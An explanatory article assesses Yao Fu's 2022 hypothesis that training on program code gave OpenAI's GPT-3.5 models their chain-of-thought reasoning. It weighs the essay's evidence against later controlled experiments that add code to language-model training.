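# Yao Fu's hypothesis that code training is the source of chain-of-thought reasoning

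## What Fu claimed, and how confidently

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) proposed the code hypothesis in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an online essay about OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the family behind the first ChatGPT. They argued that these models could work through multi-step problems probably because OpenAI had trained them on program code. They called this a hypothesis and wrote that there was no hard evidence for it.

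A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of its training is pretraining, in which it predicts tokens across a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fu's account begins with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Instruction tuning is a later, far smaller stage in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. Code training means training on program source code, either mixed into the pretraining text or in a separate stage after pretraining.

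Chain-of-thought reasoning is the writing out of intermediate steps before an answer. In a word problem from Fu's doctoral thesis, *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fu, 2025), Claire makes a three-egg omelette every morning, and the model must work out how many dozens of eggs she will eat in four weeks. A model that answers directly has to produce "7" immediately, while one that reasons in steps first writes that a week has seven days, so Claire eats 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week, then that she eats 4 × 21 = 84 eggs in four weeks, and then that 84 ÷ 12 = 7. The model predicts each line using the lines it has already written, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in a single prediction.

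In 2022 the usual way to get a model to write such steps was to show it examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before the question. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for such problems and a second model to check its answers. The technique helped only sufficiently large models. So when a researcher wrote in 2022 that a model "could do" chain of thought, they meant roughly that, given examples with steps, the model wrote steps of its own and got more answers right. Models can do this to different degrees, which caused some trouble for Fu's essay.

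### The essay and its family tree of models

Fu, then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, began writing the essay on 8 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, and released it on 11 December. The three authors did the work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. They wanted to give outside researchers a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not fully published how it built the models, so they pieced together an account from its papers, its public index of models and how the models behaved.

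They also asked readers to complain about any statement that lacked strong enough evidence. Denny Zhou, one of Wei's co-authors at Google, objected to the claim that text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-tuned model, could not do chain-of-thought reasoning at all. Fu and colleagues then wrote that it could, but significantly worse, though the old claim still appears a few paragraphs earlier in the essay. Fu last edited the page on 16 May 2023.

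In their reconstruction, OpenAI developed davinci, the original GPT-3, along two branches. It tuned one on instructions and trained the other on code, starting in 2021 with Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model for programming. The branches merge in code-davinci-002, from which all the later models descend.

| Model | Training step, as the essay reconstructs it | What the authors trace to that step |
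|---|---|---|
| davinci (2020) | Pretraining | Fluent text, world knowledge, picking up a task from examples in the prompt |
| text-davinci-001 (paper March 2022) | Instruction tuning | Following instructions, coping with unfamiliar tasks |
| code-davinci-002 (April–July 2022) | Training on text and code, then instruction tuning | Stronger coding, chain-of-thought reasoning, probably long-range dependencies |
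| text-davinci-002 (May–June 2022) | Supervised instruction tuning | Better answers without examples, at some cost to reasoning and to learning from examples |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | More detailed answers, partial recovery of learning from examples |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, on dialogue | Keeping track of a conversation, declining questions outside its knowledge |

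Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the step in the last two rows, trains a model towards the responses that human raters prefer. Fu and his co-authors thought it added little raw ability. They believed code-davinci-002 was the most capable model in the series, even for ordinary language, and that the later tuning gave up some of that capability in exchange for better behaviour.

The argument depends on the row for code-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues call this model the base of the GPT-3.5 series, but they also think it very likely that OpenAI had already tuned it on instructions. Reasoning therefore appears in their tree where code training and instruction tuning coincide, so they had to argue separately that code training was the one that mattered.

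### The wording of the claim

The essay's central claim appears in a list of abilities and their sources. Fu and colleagues write that complex reasoning with chain of thought is "likely to be a magical side product ...". It would be a side product because the obvious reason to train on code is to get a model that writes code. In one short entry, they add that another side effect is "probably" better handling of long-range dependencies, where the right next token depends on something much earlier in the text.

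Supporting observations follow the main sentence, most of them comparisons between models with code in their training data and models without. The authors then substantially qualify the claim, writing that all of these observations are correlations, that there is "still no hard evidence" that code training is "absolutely the reason", and that the source of chain-of-thought reasoning is "still an open research problem". A week later, Fu and Zhijiang Guo of Cambridge finished a Chinese translation, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (2022), which slightly strengthens the caveat by adding that the correlations are not necessarily causal.

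Fu and his co-authors also ask whether GPT-3 already had the newer abilities in dormant form and later training unlocked them, or whether later training added them. They favour the first explanation for instruction-following because instruction tuning used so little data and computation. OpenAI reported only 77,000 instructions, and Google's instruction tuning of PaLM took 0.4% as much computation as pretraining. They argue that code is different because there is much more of it (about 5% of PaLM's training data, for example), so reasoning "may be injected from code data" during pretraining.

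The argument from quantity shows that there was enough code to teach a model something, but not that the code taught it to reason. The essay is also inconsistent about whether code taught the models to reason or drew out something they had learned from ordinary text. An earlier passage lists code training among the things that *unlocked* abilities whose foundations GPT-3 already had.

The stated confidence also varies between passages. The observations call code training "the number one suspect". The next part begins by treating its "crucial role" as already identified, but a few paragraphs later the wording returns to "may". In the summary table, the entry for chain-of-thought reasoning is followed by "(why?)". The claim then appears, still qualified by "likely", in a list that opens with "We have concluded", and the closing paragraph says complex reasoning is "potentially" a side product.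 Someone quoting a single passage in good faith could make the claim sound nearly certain or quite uncertain.

They define three grades of claim in a Q&A at the end. A *conclusion* has many pieces of evidence, a *hypothesis* has positive evidence that is not strong enough, and an *educated guess* has no hard evidence, only certain factors that point to it. They class the claim that models can handle unfamiliar tasks because developers scaled up instruction tuning as a conclusion, based on at least four papers. They call it an educated guess that GPT-3.5 came from a larger base model than the original GPT-3. They consider the claim that tuning unlocks abilities rather than injecting them a hypothesis so strong "that it is hard not to believe". They call the code claim "a hypothesis we tend to believe".

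That puts the code claim third of the four, above only the guess about the base model. By the authors' own definitions it might belong a step lower, since they use the phrase "no hard evidence" both for the code claim and for an educated guess. They evidently gave the correlations some weight. How much weight the correlations deserve depends on how similar the compared models were in everything except code, and the authors knew little about that because OpenAI had not told them.

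### What became of the claim

Fu's confidence seems to have changed little over the next two years. In May 2023, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) compiled the scores of 19 models on six sets of test problems. Meta's LLaMA-65B nearly matched code-davinci-002 on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, with 63.4% against 64.5%. On GSM8K it trailed by 50.9% to 66.6%, "presumably because it is not trained on code".

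Here Fu uses the old hypothesis as an explanation, qualified with "presumably", but it fits this case poorly. About 4.5% of LLaMA's training data was code from GitHub, close to the 5% for which the 2022 essay had counted PaLM as a model trained on code. Some of the gap also came from the prompts. Code-davinci-002 got its 66.6% with specially chosen examples that had many reasoning steps, a method from Fu's own earlier work. With the standard examples it got 61.0%, according to the results that Fu reprints in the thesis. That leaves a gap of about ten points between two models that differed in many ways besides code.

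At the end of 2024, Fu introduced some new conjectures about how models reason and recalled that "I and a group of concurrent researchers" had proposed in 2022 that coding improves reasoning (Fu, 2024). Fu still calls this a hypothesis and values it for the research it prompted. Fu treats the new conjectures the same way, tending to believe them but admitting that they lack concrete evidence and asking for controlled experiments.

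The same label now covered a different claim. "Coding improves reasoning" is a claim about a benefit, and anyone with enough computing power can test it by training one model with code and another without. The 2022 essay made a historical claim, that particular OpenAI models got their reasoning from code training, and outsiders cannot rerun those training runs. A third claim, stronger than either, is that a model *needs* code to learn to reason. The essay comes close to this when it notes that GPT-3 had no code training and could not do chain of thought. Code could easily help without being necessary. It could also help in general but have contributed little to OpenAI's models in 2022, if their reasoning came mostly from a larger base model or better text.

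In the thesis, Fu names the 2022 essay among the writings that heavily influenced it, but argues that all stages of a model's development contribute to its reasoning. Fu supports this with a breakdown of gains on GSM8K. Moving from the smallest to the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family raises accuracy from 14.6% to 56.8%. Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning raise the accuracy of another model, about the size of the largest one, from 58.5% to 85.2%. Fu thinks the pretrained model sets the upper limit, and that its quality depends on its scale and the composition of its data. Code would be one part of that composition, so this view is compatible with the old hypothesis, but it is a much weaker claim than calling code the number one suspect.

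Other researchers have not always repeated the caveats. In its opening review of earlier work, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of which properties of code affect reasoning, lists the essay first among recent work that "has found" that training on code can improve a model's reasoning. Fu, Peng and Khot had trained no models for the essay; they had compared models that other people had built, and said so. The lay summary of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, which reports on models trained on carefully separated kinds of data, more accurately says that researchers "often assume" that code helps.

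## The evidence from OpenAI's models and its weaknesses

Fu and colleagues settled on code training mainly by elimination. They compared code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, the two new models of mid-2022, with the original GPT-3 and found two major differences, instruction tuning and code training. The new models could reason step by step, and the researchers believed that GPT-3 could not, so one of the two differences had to be responsible. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-001 on instructions but presumably not on code, and that model reasoned poorly. This seemed to rule out instruction tuning and left code as the "number one suspect".

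The argument works only if GPT-3 and text-davinci-001 really couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning, and if text-davinci-001 had little or no code training. Instruction tuning must also have much the same effect on any base model, since otherwise it might improve an old model only a little and a better one a lot. Most importantly, OpenAI must have made no other change that matters between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002. All these conditions are doubtful, and several of the reasons for doubt are in the essay itself.

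### From "cannot" to "can, but worse"

Fu and colleagues did not change their conclusion after Denny Zhou's correction about text-davinci-001. A February 2023 repost, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, still shows the deleted "cannot" beside its replacement.

The correction weakens the argument more than its size suggests. If an ability is absent from one model and present in the next, the cause should be something that only the second model had, and there may be few candidates. But if the ability was weak and became strong, the cause could be anything that generally improves a model, including more parameters, better text and longer training, which leaves too many candidates to identify the cause by elimination.

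The claim about the original GPT-3 needs the same correction. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3 alongside LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Worked examples raised LaMDA's accuracy from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K and from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. They found comparable results for GPT-3, with chain of thought outperforming ordinary prompting "by a large margin on all tasks".

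A footnote in the same paper casts some doubt on the other half of the argument, that instruction tuning is not the source of chain-of-thought reasoning. On a task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, GPT-3 scored 28.4% and a model that the paper calls only "text-davinci" scored 55.8%. Since text-davinci-002 did not yet exist, this must have been one of OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning may therefore have nearly doubled the score on at least one multi-step task.

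*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on getting models to solve problems by writing programs, reports that text-davinci-001 scores 26.5% on GSM8K with written steps, far below code-davinci-002's 65.6%. But 26.5% is above the 19.7% that code-davinci-002 scores when it has to answer directly, so the word "cannot" was very inaccurate.

Another edit weakens text-davinci-001 as a comparison. Fu and colleagues first described the 001 models as code-only or text-only, then changed "only" to "mainly" and added that the training was "still a mixture of text and code". Elsewhere they still presume that OpenAI did not tune text-davinci-001 on code. Both statements could be true if the code came in during pretraining, but then text-davinci-001 is no longer an example of a model that was instruction-tuned but never trained on code.

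### A different base model

Fu and colleagues thought it highly likely that OpenAI had not built code-davinci-002 on the original GPT-3. GPT-3's web text dated from 2016 to 2019, while the newer model's training data ran to 2021. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and code-davinci-002 could take in 8,192 (the essay originally gave 4,096). GPT models represent each position in a text separately, so a model trained on only 2,048 positions handles the 5,000th poorly, and OpenAI could hardly have extended the old model's limit without further training. They also suggested that OpenAI might have used a sparse mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. This design lets developers add parameters with little extra computation per token, so GPT-3.5 could have been much larger than GPT-3.

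They raised these points when considering whether outsiders could reproduce GPT-3.5 by further training OPT, Meta's open approximation of GPT-3. They did not apply them to the elimination argument, where the points matter more. A new base model adds newer text, a longer context window and perhaps size to the list of differences, and the evidence from text-davinci-001 can't rule out any of these. The longer window is also an obvious rival explanation for the better handling of long-range dependencies, which the essay attributes to code.

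A better base model might well reason better without help from code. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When trained on the same data, models with equal loss performed alike regardless of size, and on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. So an ability can seem to appear suddenly when a model has simply become better at prediction. Because the training data didn't vary, the result doesn't show whether adding code would help.

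The comparison most damaging to Fu's hypothesis is between two of OpenAI's own code models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave both the same eight worked examples. Code-davinci-001 solved 14.6% of GSM8K and code-davinci-002 solved 60.1%. Both are Codex models trained on code, so the mere presence of code training can't explain the 45-point gap. The newer model also scored far higher on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, with 94.0% against 63.1%, which suggests that it was better all round. OpenAI may have trained it on more or better code, but nothing published about the two models shows this.

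Later tuning also changed the scores substantially. Gao and colleagues measured 46.9% on GSM8K for text-davinci-002 and 65.3% for text-davinci-003, both with chain-of-thought prompting. If both models descend from code-davinci-002, as the essay holds, they share the same code training, and the 18.4-point gap comes from differences in tuning.

### The other observations

PaLM had code in its training data and could reason in steps. But it was also about three times the size of GPT-3, with more than twice as many training tokens, and there was no version trained without code to compare it with. The essay gives the share of code in PaLM's training data as 5% in one place and 8% in another, though the argument doesn't depend on which is right. The 8% is probably a slip, since Fu and colleagues' Chinese translation has 5% in both places.

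The essay also compares 159 GB of code with GPT-3's 570 GB of training text, a ratio of about 28%. The code figure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex. The two datasets were separate, and if OpenAI had pooled them, code would have made up about 22% of the total. The 159 GB was used to train the 12-billion-parameter Codex of 2021, so it gives only a rough idea of how much code OpenAI might have used for code-davinci-002 a year later.

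Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, appears in the list because it "supposedly" ran on a 12-billion-parameter model and could do chain of thought. Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain of thought only at around 100 billion parameters, and their smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with no steps. A measured gain in a small code model would therefore suggest that code training lowers the size needed, but the essay gives no score for Copilot.

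Better evidence comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project usually called HELM that tested 30 models under uniform conditions. In HELM, code models consistently beat text models on reasoning, even when the problems were in ordinary language. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1%, text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, and no other model scored above 16%. On artificial reasoning problems in ordinary language, the same two models scored 72.7% and 65.1%, while the next-best text model, OPT, scored 29.4%.

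HELM counts text-davinci-002 as a text model, but in Fu's family tree it descends from code-davinci-002. If so, the correlation between code training and reasoning is stronger than Liang and colleagues reported. However, the two models far ahead of the rest then share a base model, with the same newer data and the same unknown size, so they aren't independent evidence. Fu's essay also cites the 12-billion-parameter code-cushman-001 as a code model with strong reasoning in HELM, but its GSM8K score must be 16% or lower.

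Code-davinci-002's record on GSM8K adds little support for Fu's hypothesis, because it doesn't show why the model did best. The record also depended on specially chosen prompts. With ordinary prompts, the model scored only slightly higher than PaLM on GSM8K (60.1% against 56.5%, according to Wang and colleagues) and lower on SVAMP, another set of word problems (75.8% against 79.0%).

The last argument is an intuition that procedural programming, in which a program is a sequence of instructions, resembles solving a problem step by step, and that object-oriented programming, which divides a program into interacting parts, resembles breaking a hard problem into easier ones. The resemblance is real, but a program usually states operations without their results, which is an important difference from chain of thought. For example, a program multiplies the number of bagels by the price and stores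 the answer under a name, but the value of that answer appears only when a computer runs the code. In a chain of thought, the model writes down each result and can use it in the next step.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows the difference between planning a solution and working out the answer. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 72.0% when it wrote a Python program for each problem and an interpreter ran it. When the model wrote the program and then had to give the answer itself, it scored 23.2%, close to the 19.7% it scored by answering directly. It scored 65.6% when it wrote its steps in English. The model could plan a solution in code very well, but the code gave it almost no help in working out the answer. Code training might still have taught it to plan, but that is a narrower claim than the one in Fu's essay.

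### Injected or unlocked

Fu and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning had unlocked existing abilities because it used little data, and that code training had injected a new one because it used much more. But a large amount of data can also unlock an existing ability, so the inference about code holds only if GPT-3 lacked that ability.

Wei's results suggest that the original GPT-3 already had some chain-of-thought ability, since eight worked examples in the prompt were enough to get useful steps out of it without any change to its parameters. If code training contributed to later models' reasoning, it probably strengthened an ability that was already there. The essay first said that if GPT-3 had these abilities then OPT should have them too, but a later edit moved slightly towards this view, saying they "might be partially in OPT".

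The timing of the code training is also uncertain. OpenAI made the first Codex by training an already pretrained GPT-3 variant on code. Fu and colleagues guessed that code-davinci-002 was instead trained on code during pretraining.

### The proposed three-model test

They did propose separating the two kinds of training by comparing code-cushman-001, T5 and Flan-T5. T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 is the same model after instruction tuning. Code-cushman-001 has 12 billion parameters and was trained on code. According to the essay, the three have similar sizes and training text, so they differ only in code and instruction training. Nobody had made the comparison at the time.

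Half of this evidence, the comparison of T5 with Flan-T5, is a good test of the effect of Google's tuning, because the two models share an architecture and a pretraining run. But the tuning data included worked solutions to reasoning problems, so a gain on GSM8K might come from practice at that kind of problem rather than from learning to follow instructions in general.

The comparison between T5 and code-cushman-001 is much worse. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, and it learned by filling in missing stretches of text. Code-cushman-001 has a single network that predicts the next token. The training text differs too, since by the essay's own breakdown about 40% of GPT-3's data came from sources other than the web crawl that both models used. If code-cushman-001 reasoned better, any of these differences could be the reason. All three models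 are also far below the size at which Wei and colleagues saw any benefit from written steps, so all three would probably have scored low. The right control for code-cushman-001 was the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 variant it came from, which OpenAI apparently did not release.

### Models that separate code from reasoning

Code training would not be necessary if a model could reason in steps without it, and it would not be sufficient if a model that had it reasoned badly. Code could still help in either case. The table gives the GSM8K scores that models of the period got when they wrote out their steps. The scores come from two sources, which differ by 5.5 points on the same model, so small differences between one source's scores and the other's mean little.

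| Model | Code in training | GSM8K with steps | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | No code dataset | 4.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| code-davinci-001 | Yes | 14.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | Some, from web pages | 17.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| text-davinci-001 | Uncertain | 26.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| PaLM (540 billion) | About 5% | 56.5% | Wang and colleagues |
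| code-davinci-002 | Yes | 60.1%, 65.6% | Wang and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |

The best counterexample to the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning requires code training is the original GPT-3, which the essay treats as having no code training but which still gained from worked examples. Its web text must have contained some code, so it refutes only the need for deliberate code training, not the need for any code. LaMDA is a weaker counterexample. Wei and colleagues describe its data as web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, but Google's account of LaMDA lists programming forums and tutorials among those documents.

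UL2, another Google model, provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis. It solved 4.1% of GSM8K problems and did no better than chance on a task about whether a flipped coin is still heads up, but it may have done poorly because it was too small, at 20 billion parameters.

Code-davinci-001 is the clearest evidence that code training is not sufficient for chain-of-thought reasoning, since it did badly even though Wang and colleagues list it at GPT-3's full 175 billion parameters. Code-cushman-001 also did badly, but its smaller size could explain that. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had programming languages in its training data and was among the HELM models that scored no higher than 16%. It was large enough, but it was also trained on dozens of human languages, which may have weakened its performance on problems in English.

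These cases don't rule out a weaker version of the hypothesis, that a model needs code to reason *well*. Every model in the table that scored above 30% was trained on a substantial amount of code. But these models were also the largest or the newest, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google could retrain them without the code to find out which of these factors mattered.

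## Experiments that add code to training

From 2023 onwards, several groups directly tested the general claim that code helps a model reason by training their own models with and without code. Most of these models were less than a fiftieth the size of GPT-3.

### Two ways to add code

A developer who adds code to a training set must either take something else out or train for longer. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried both. They describe each training set by its share of code, *m*:

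code tokens = *m* × total tokens

text tokens = (1 − *m*) × total tokens

In a fixed-budget comparison, which they call "competitive", the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code displaces text. At *m* = 0.5 the model sees 66 billion tokens of each. In an additive comparison the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top, so

total tokens = text tokens / (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.25, the total is 176 billion tokens. At *m* = 0.5, it is 132 / 0.5 = 264 billion, twice as many as the text-only model is trained on. The total grows without limit as *m* approaches 1, so Petty and colleagues stopped at one half.

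A fixed-budget comparison suits a developer who must decide how to use a set amount of computing power. But the result combines what the model gained from code with what it lost by training on less text. If a model does badly when 90% of its training data is code, the cause may be too little English. If the score doesn't change, a benefit from code may have cancelled out a loss from the missing text.

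In an additive comparison, every model trains on the same amount of text, and some also train on code. The models with code therefore train for longer, which usually improves a model whatever the data. To account for this, Petty and colleagues trained extra text-only models on the same total number of tokens as each model with code. They could then compare a model trained on 132 billion tokens each of text and code with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text, to see whether the code helped more than extra text would have.

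### An early test on Chinese models

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), Ma, Liu and colleagues set out to test the idea in Fu's essay. They write in the introduction that earlier researchers, including Fu, had "verified" that models trained on code reason well, but they later concede that the existing models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of code.

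Ma, Liu and colleagues trained CodePanGu, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 100 GB of mainly Chinese text and 50 GB of Python code. They compared it with PanGu, an existing text-only model, in versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they inserted each possible answer into a template and chose the version to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those for a control they added in the final version of their paper (2024).

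| Test | PanGu 2.6B | PanGu 2.6B with 50 GB more text | CodePanGu 2.6B | PanGu 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 36.36 | 40.90 | 45.45 |
| JEC-QA (law) | 27.00 | 27.20 | 28.70 | 27.00 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 45.93 | 45.96 | 46.06 | 45.18 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | 32.24 | 32.54 | 36.12 | 35.52 |

CodePanGu beat the text-only model of its own size on all four tests and the larger model on three. Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning.

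In this additive comparison, the models differed in more than code. Petty and colleagues count about 42 billion training tokens for CodePanGu and about 26.5 billion for the smaller PanGu. The models also had different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, with vocabularies of 130,044 and 40,000, so the two token counts aren't strictly comparable. Petty and colleagues also note differences in the models' internal design and training settings. The extra-text control partly answers the objection about quantity, since adding 50 GB of text raised no score by more than 0.3 points, but the other differences apparently remain.

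A bigger problem is that CodePanGu's gain of 4.5 points in logic was almost certainly one question. The logic scores fit 8, 9 and 10 correct answers out of 22. The questions come from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the developers withhold the answers to the test split, and Ma and colleagues write that they used development questions where test sets weren't public. The copy on Hugging Face has 231 logic questions. By the site's count, 204 are in the test split, and the developers set aside five questions per subject as worked examples, which leaves 22 for validation.

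One more right answer in 22 could easily be luck, but Ma and colleagues give the logic result a p-value of about four in a million. They ran the significance test on "predicted scores", presumably the numbers the model assigned to the answers rather than the count of correct ones.

The best result in the table is for analogies. The percentages are consistent with a set of 335 questions. If so, CodePanGu answered 13 more correctly than the smaller PanGu, a gap that could still be due to chance. The law and science tests may be too insensitive to show much. PanGu with 13 billion parameters did no better on them than PanGu with 2.6 billion, so a gain of 0.13 points in science from adding code is very weak evidence that code helps.

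Ma and colleagues also tested chain of thought, but they supplied the reasoning in the input. This raised the text-only model's score by 22.8 points on ScienceQA and CodePanGu's by 24.2. On E-KAR the gains were 37.3 and 36.7 points. Both models benefited about equally, so code training did little to help a model use reasoning it was given. A sample E-KAR explanation in the paper works through all four options and ends by naming the correct one. If the inputs looked like that, the models needed to do little more than repeat the stated answer. The test can't show whether code training helps a model produce the reasoning steps itself, which is what Fu had suggested.

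CodePanGu did worse than the text-only model on DuReader, a reading comprehension test, scoring 8.7 against 15.3 for overlap with the correct answer. The 2023 version of the paper describes the effect of code on such tasks as mostly small and sometimes beneficial. The 2024 version says the effect may be negative in most cases, although its abstract still reports "almost" no negative transfer.

As further support, the final version cites Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. On GSM8K, Code Llama scored 5.16% against Llama 2's 3.49% at 7 billion parameters, and 12.13% against 10.84% at 13 billion. Petty and colleagues note that in such pairs the code model has had more training as well as more code.

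### Code before mathematics

The most direct test of written reasoning is in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. To find out what a model should learn before mathematics, the researchers trained copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, followed by 150 billion tokens of mathematics. They trained other copies on mathematics alone, or on code and mathematics mixed together.

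They then showed each model a few worked examples and had it write out its own steps on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. In a separate test, the models wrote Python programs, and a computer ran them to get the answers.

| Further training | GSM8K, written steps | MATH, written steps | GSM8K, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| General text | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
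| Code | 5.9% | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| Mathematics | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% |

Shao and colleagues compared training on code with training on general text before mathematics, using 550 billion tokens in each case. The model trained on code first scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 0.9 points higher on MATH. They concluded that code training improves reasoning, "at least for mathematical reasoning".

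Half of code's 2.8-point lead over general text on GSM8K arises because general text followed by mathematics did worse than mathematics alone. Adding 400 billion tokens of code to the mathematics training raised scores by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH, while the 150 billion tokens of mathematics had raised them by 17.6 and 10.1. Shao and colleagues give one score per recipe and don't measure how much it would vary if they trained the model again, so differences of a point or two may not appear again.

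When Shao and colleagues mixed code and mathematics in a single stage, the model did worse at solving problems in written steps than one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone. They suggest that a model this small can't absorb both at once. The order of training could also explain the drop. With code first, the model trains entirely on mathematics for its last 150 billion tokens, whereas mathematics makes up only 27% of the mixture throughout. Because the same code helped in one arrangement and hurt in another, and the timing of code-davinci-002's code training is uncertain, these results are hard to carry over to that model.

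Code by itself raised the score on the Python test from 2.7% to 12.4%, but raised the score for steps written in English only from 2.9% to 5.9%. This fits the gap that Gao and colleagues found between planning a solution and working out the answer.

The starting model already solved 12.2% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so it had almost certainly seen code before. The experiment therefore tests the effect of additional code rather than a first exposure to code. Code training raised the HumanEval score to 25.0%, but the mathematics stage returned it to 12.2%. The model kept its small lead in mathematics despite losing its programming gains, which suggests that the two abilities don't simply rise and fall together.

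### How much code, and for which tasks

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. To test how much code to use, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%.

The reasoning score combines tests such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. None of these requires written steps. The score was highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model's. This gain is relative, so a score of 50% would rise to 51.7%. The benefit lasted up to about 75% code, but with only code the score was 18.3% below the text-only model's. Factual knowledge declined from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

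The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for reasoning, 8.2%, from a different experiment in which Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on equal parts code and text and then mainly on text. A model that began with code alone and then moved to text gained 8.8%, while one that kept an even mixture throughout gained 3.2%. As in DeepSeek's experiment, the order seems to matter at least as much as the presence of code. However, the model with the largest reasoning gain had a knowledge score about 14% below the text-only model's, according to the paper's figures.

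The results are also harder to interpret because Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup, such as HTML, CSS and Markdown, as code. Markup made up a fifth of the code used for the model that began with code alone. It describes a document's appearance or structure, and a Markdown file is often ordinary prose with a few formatting symbols. In another test, on models trained only on code, replacing 20% of the programs with markup raised the reasoning score by 2.8%, and replacing 15% with related material, such as programmers' questions and answers, raised it by 6.3%. Some of the benefit credited to code may therefore come from the prose around it, and *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) later separated executable code from documents that mix code and text. But Aryabumi and colleagues got their largest gain, 9%, by replacing 10% of the programs with synthetic Python problems whose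 solutions had been formally verified, so the quality of the code probably matters too.

Petty and colleagues used still smaller models, with 374 million parameters, but trained each version five times from different random starting points. They mainly studied whether a model could combine familiar parts in new ways, and did not look at chain of thought. In one task, COGS, the model turns an English sentence into a logical formula. For example, the training data might include "hedgehog" only as the object of a verb, and the model must then handle a sentence in which it is the subject.

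More code helped on this task and on a version with simpler formulas. For the harder sentences in the simpler version, the trend line rises by 14.7 points from no code to all code in the fixed-budget comparison. In the additive comparison, the slope is 16.5 points, or about 8 points over the range that Petty and colleagues tested. They found almost no change in how well the models closed brackets, so the models had apparently become better at working out who did what to whom, rather than at writing tidy formulas.

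Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. In the fixed-budget comparison, the benefit peaked at 40–50% code. But the models got worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implied, and general knowledge. These losses also appeared in the additive comparison, where every model was trained on the same amount of English, so a reduction in English text can't fully explain them. On the harder passive sentences, the models trained with code did worse than models trained on the same amount of extra text instead.

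Petty and colleagues used BigBench, a large collection of tasks, to judge the overall effect of code. In the fixed-budget comparison on multiple-choice questions, code made results vary more from task to task and improved the top quarter of results, but it did not significantly raise the average. They write in their discussion that code improves performance "in aggregate", which is more than this test supports.

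Aryabumi and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but didn't test this because of the cost, according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*. Later work gives some reason for caution about that expectation. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share of code correlated weakly with higher scores in the smaller models (0.12) and more strongly with lower scores in the larger ones (−0.68).

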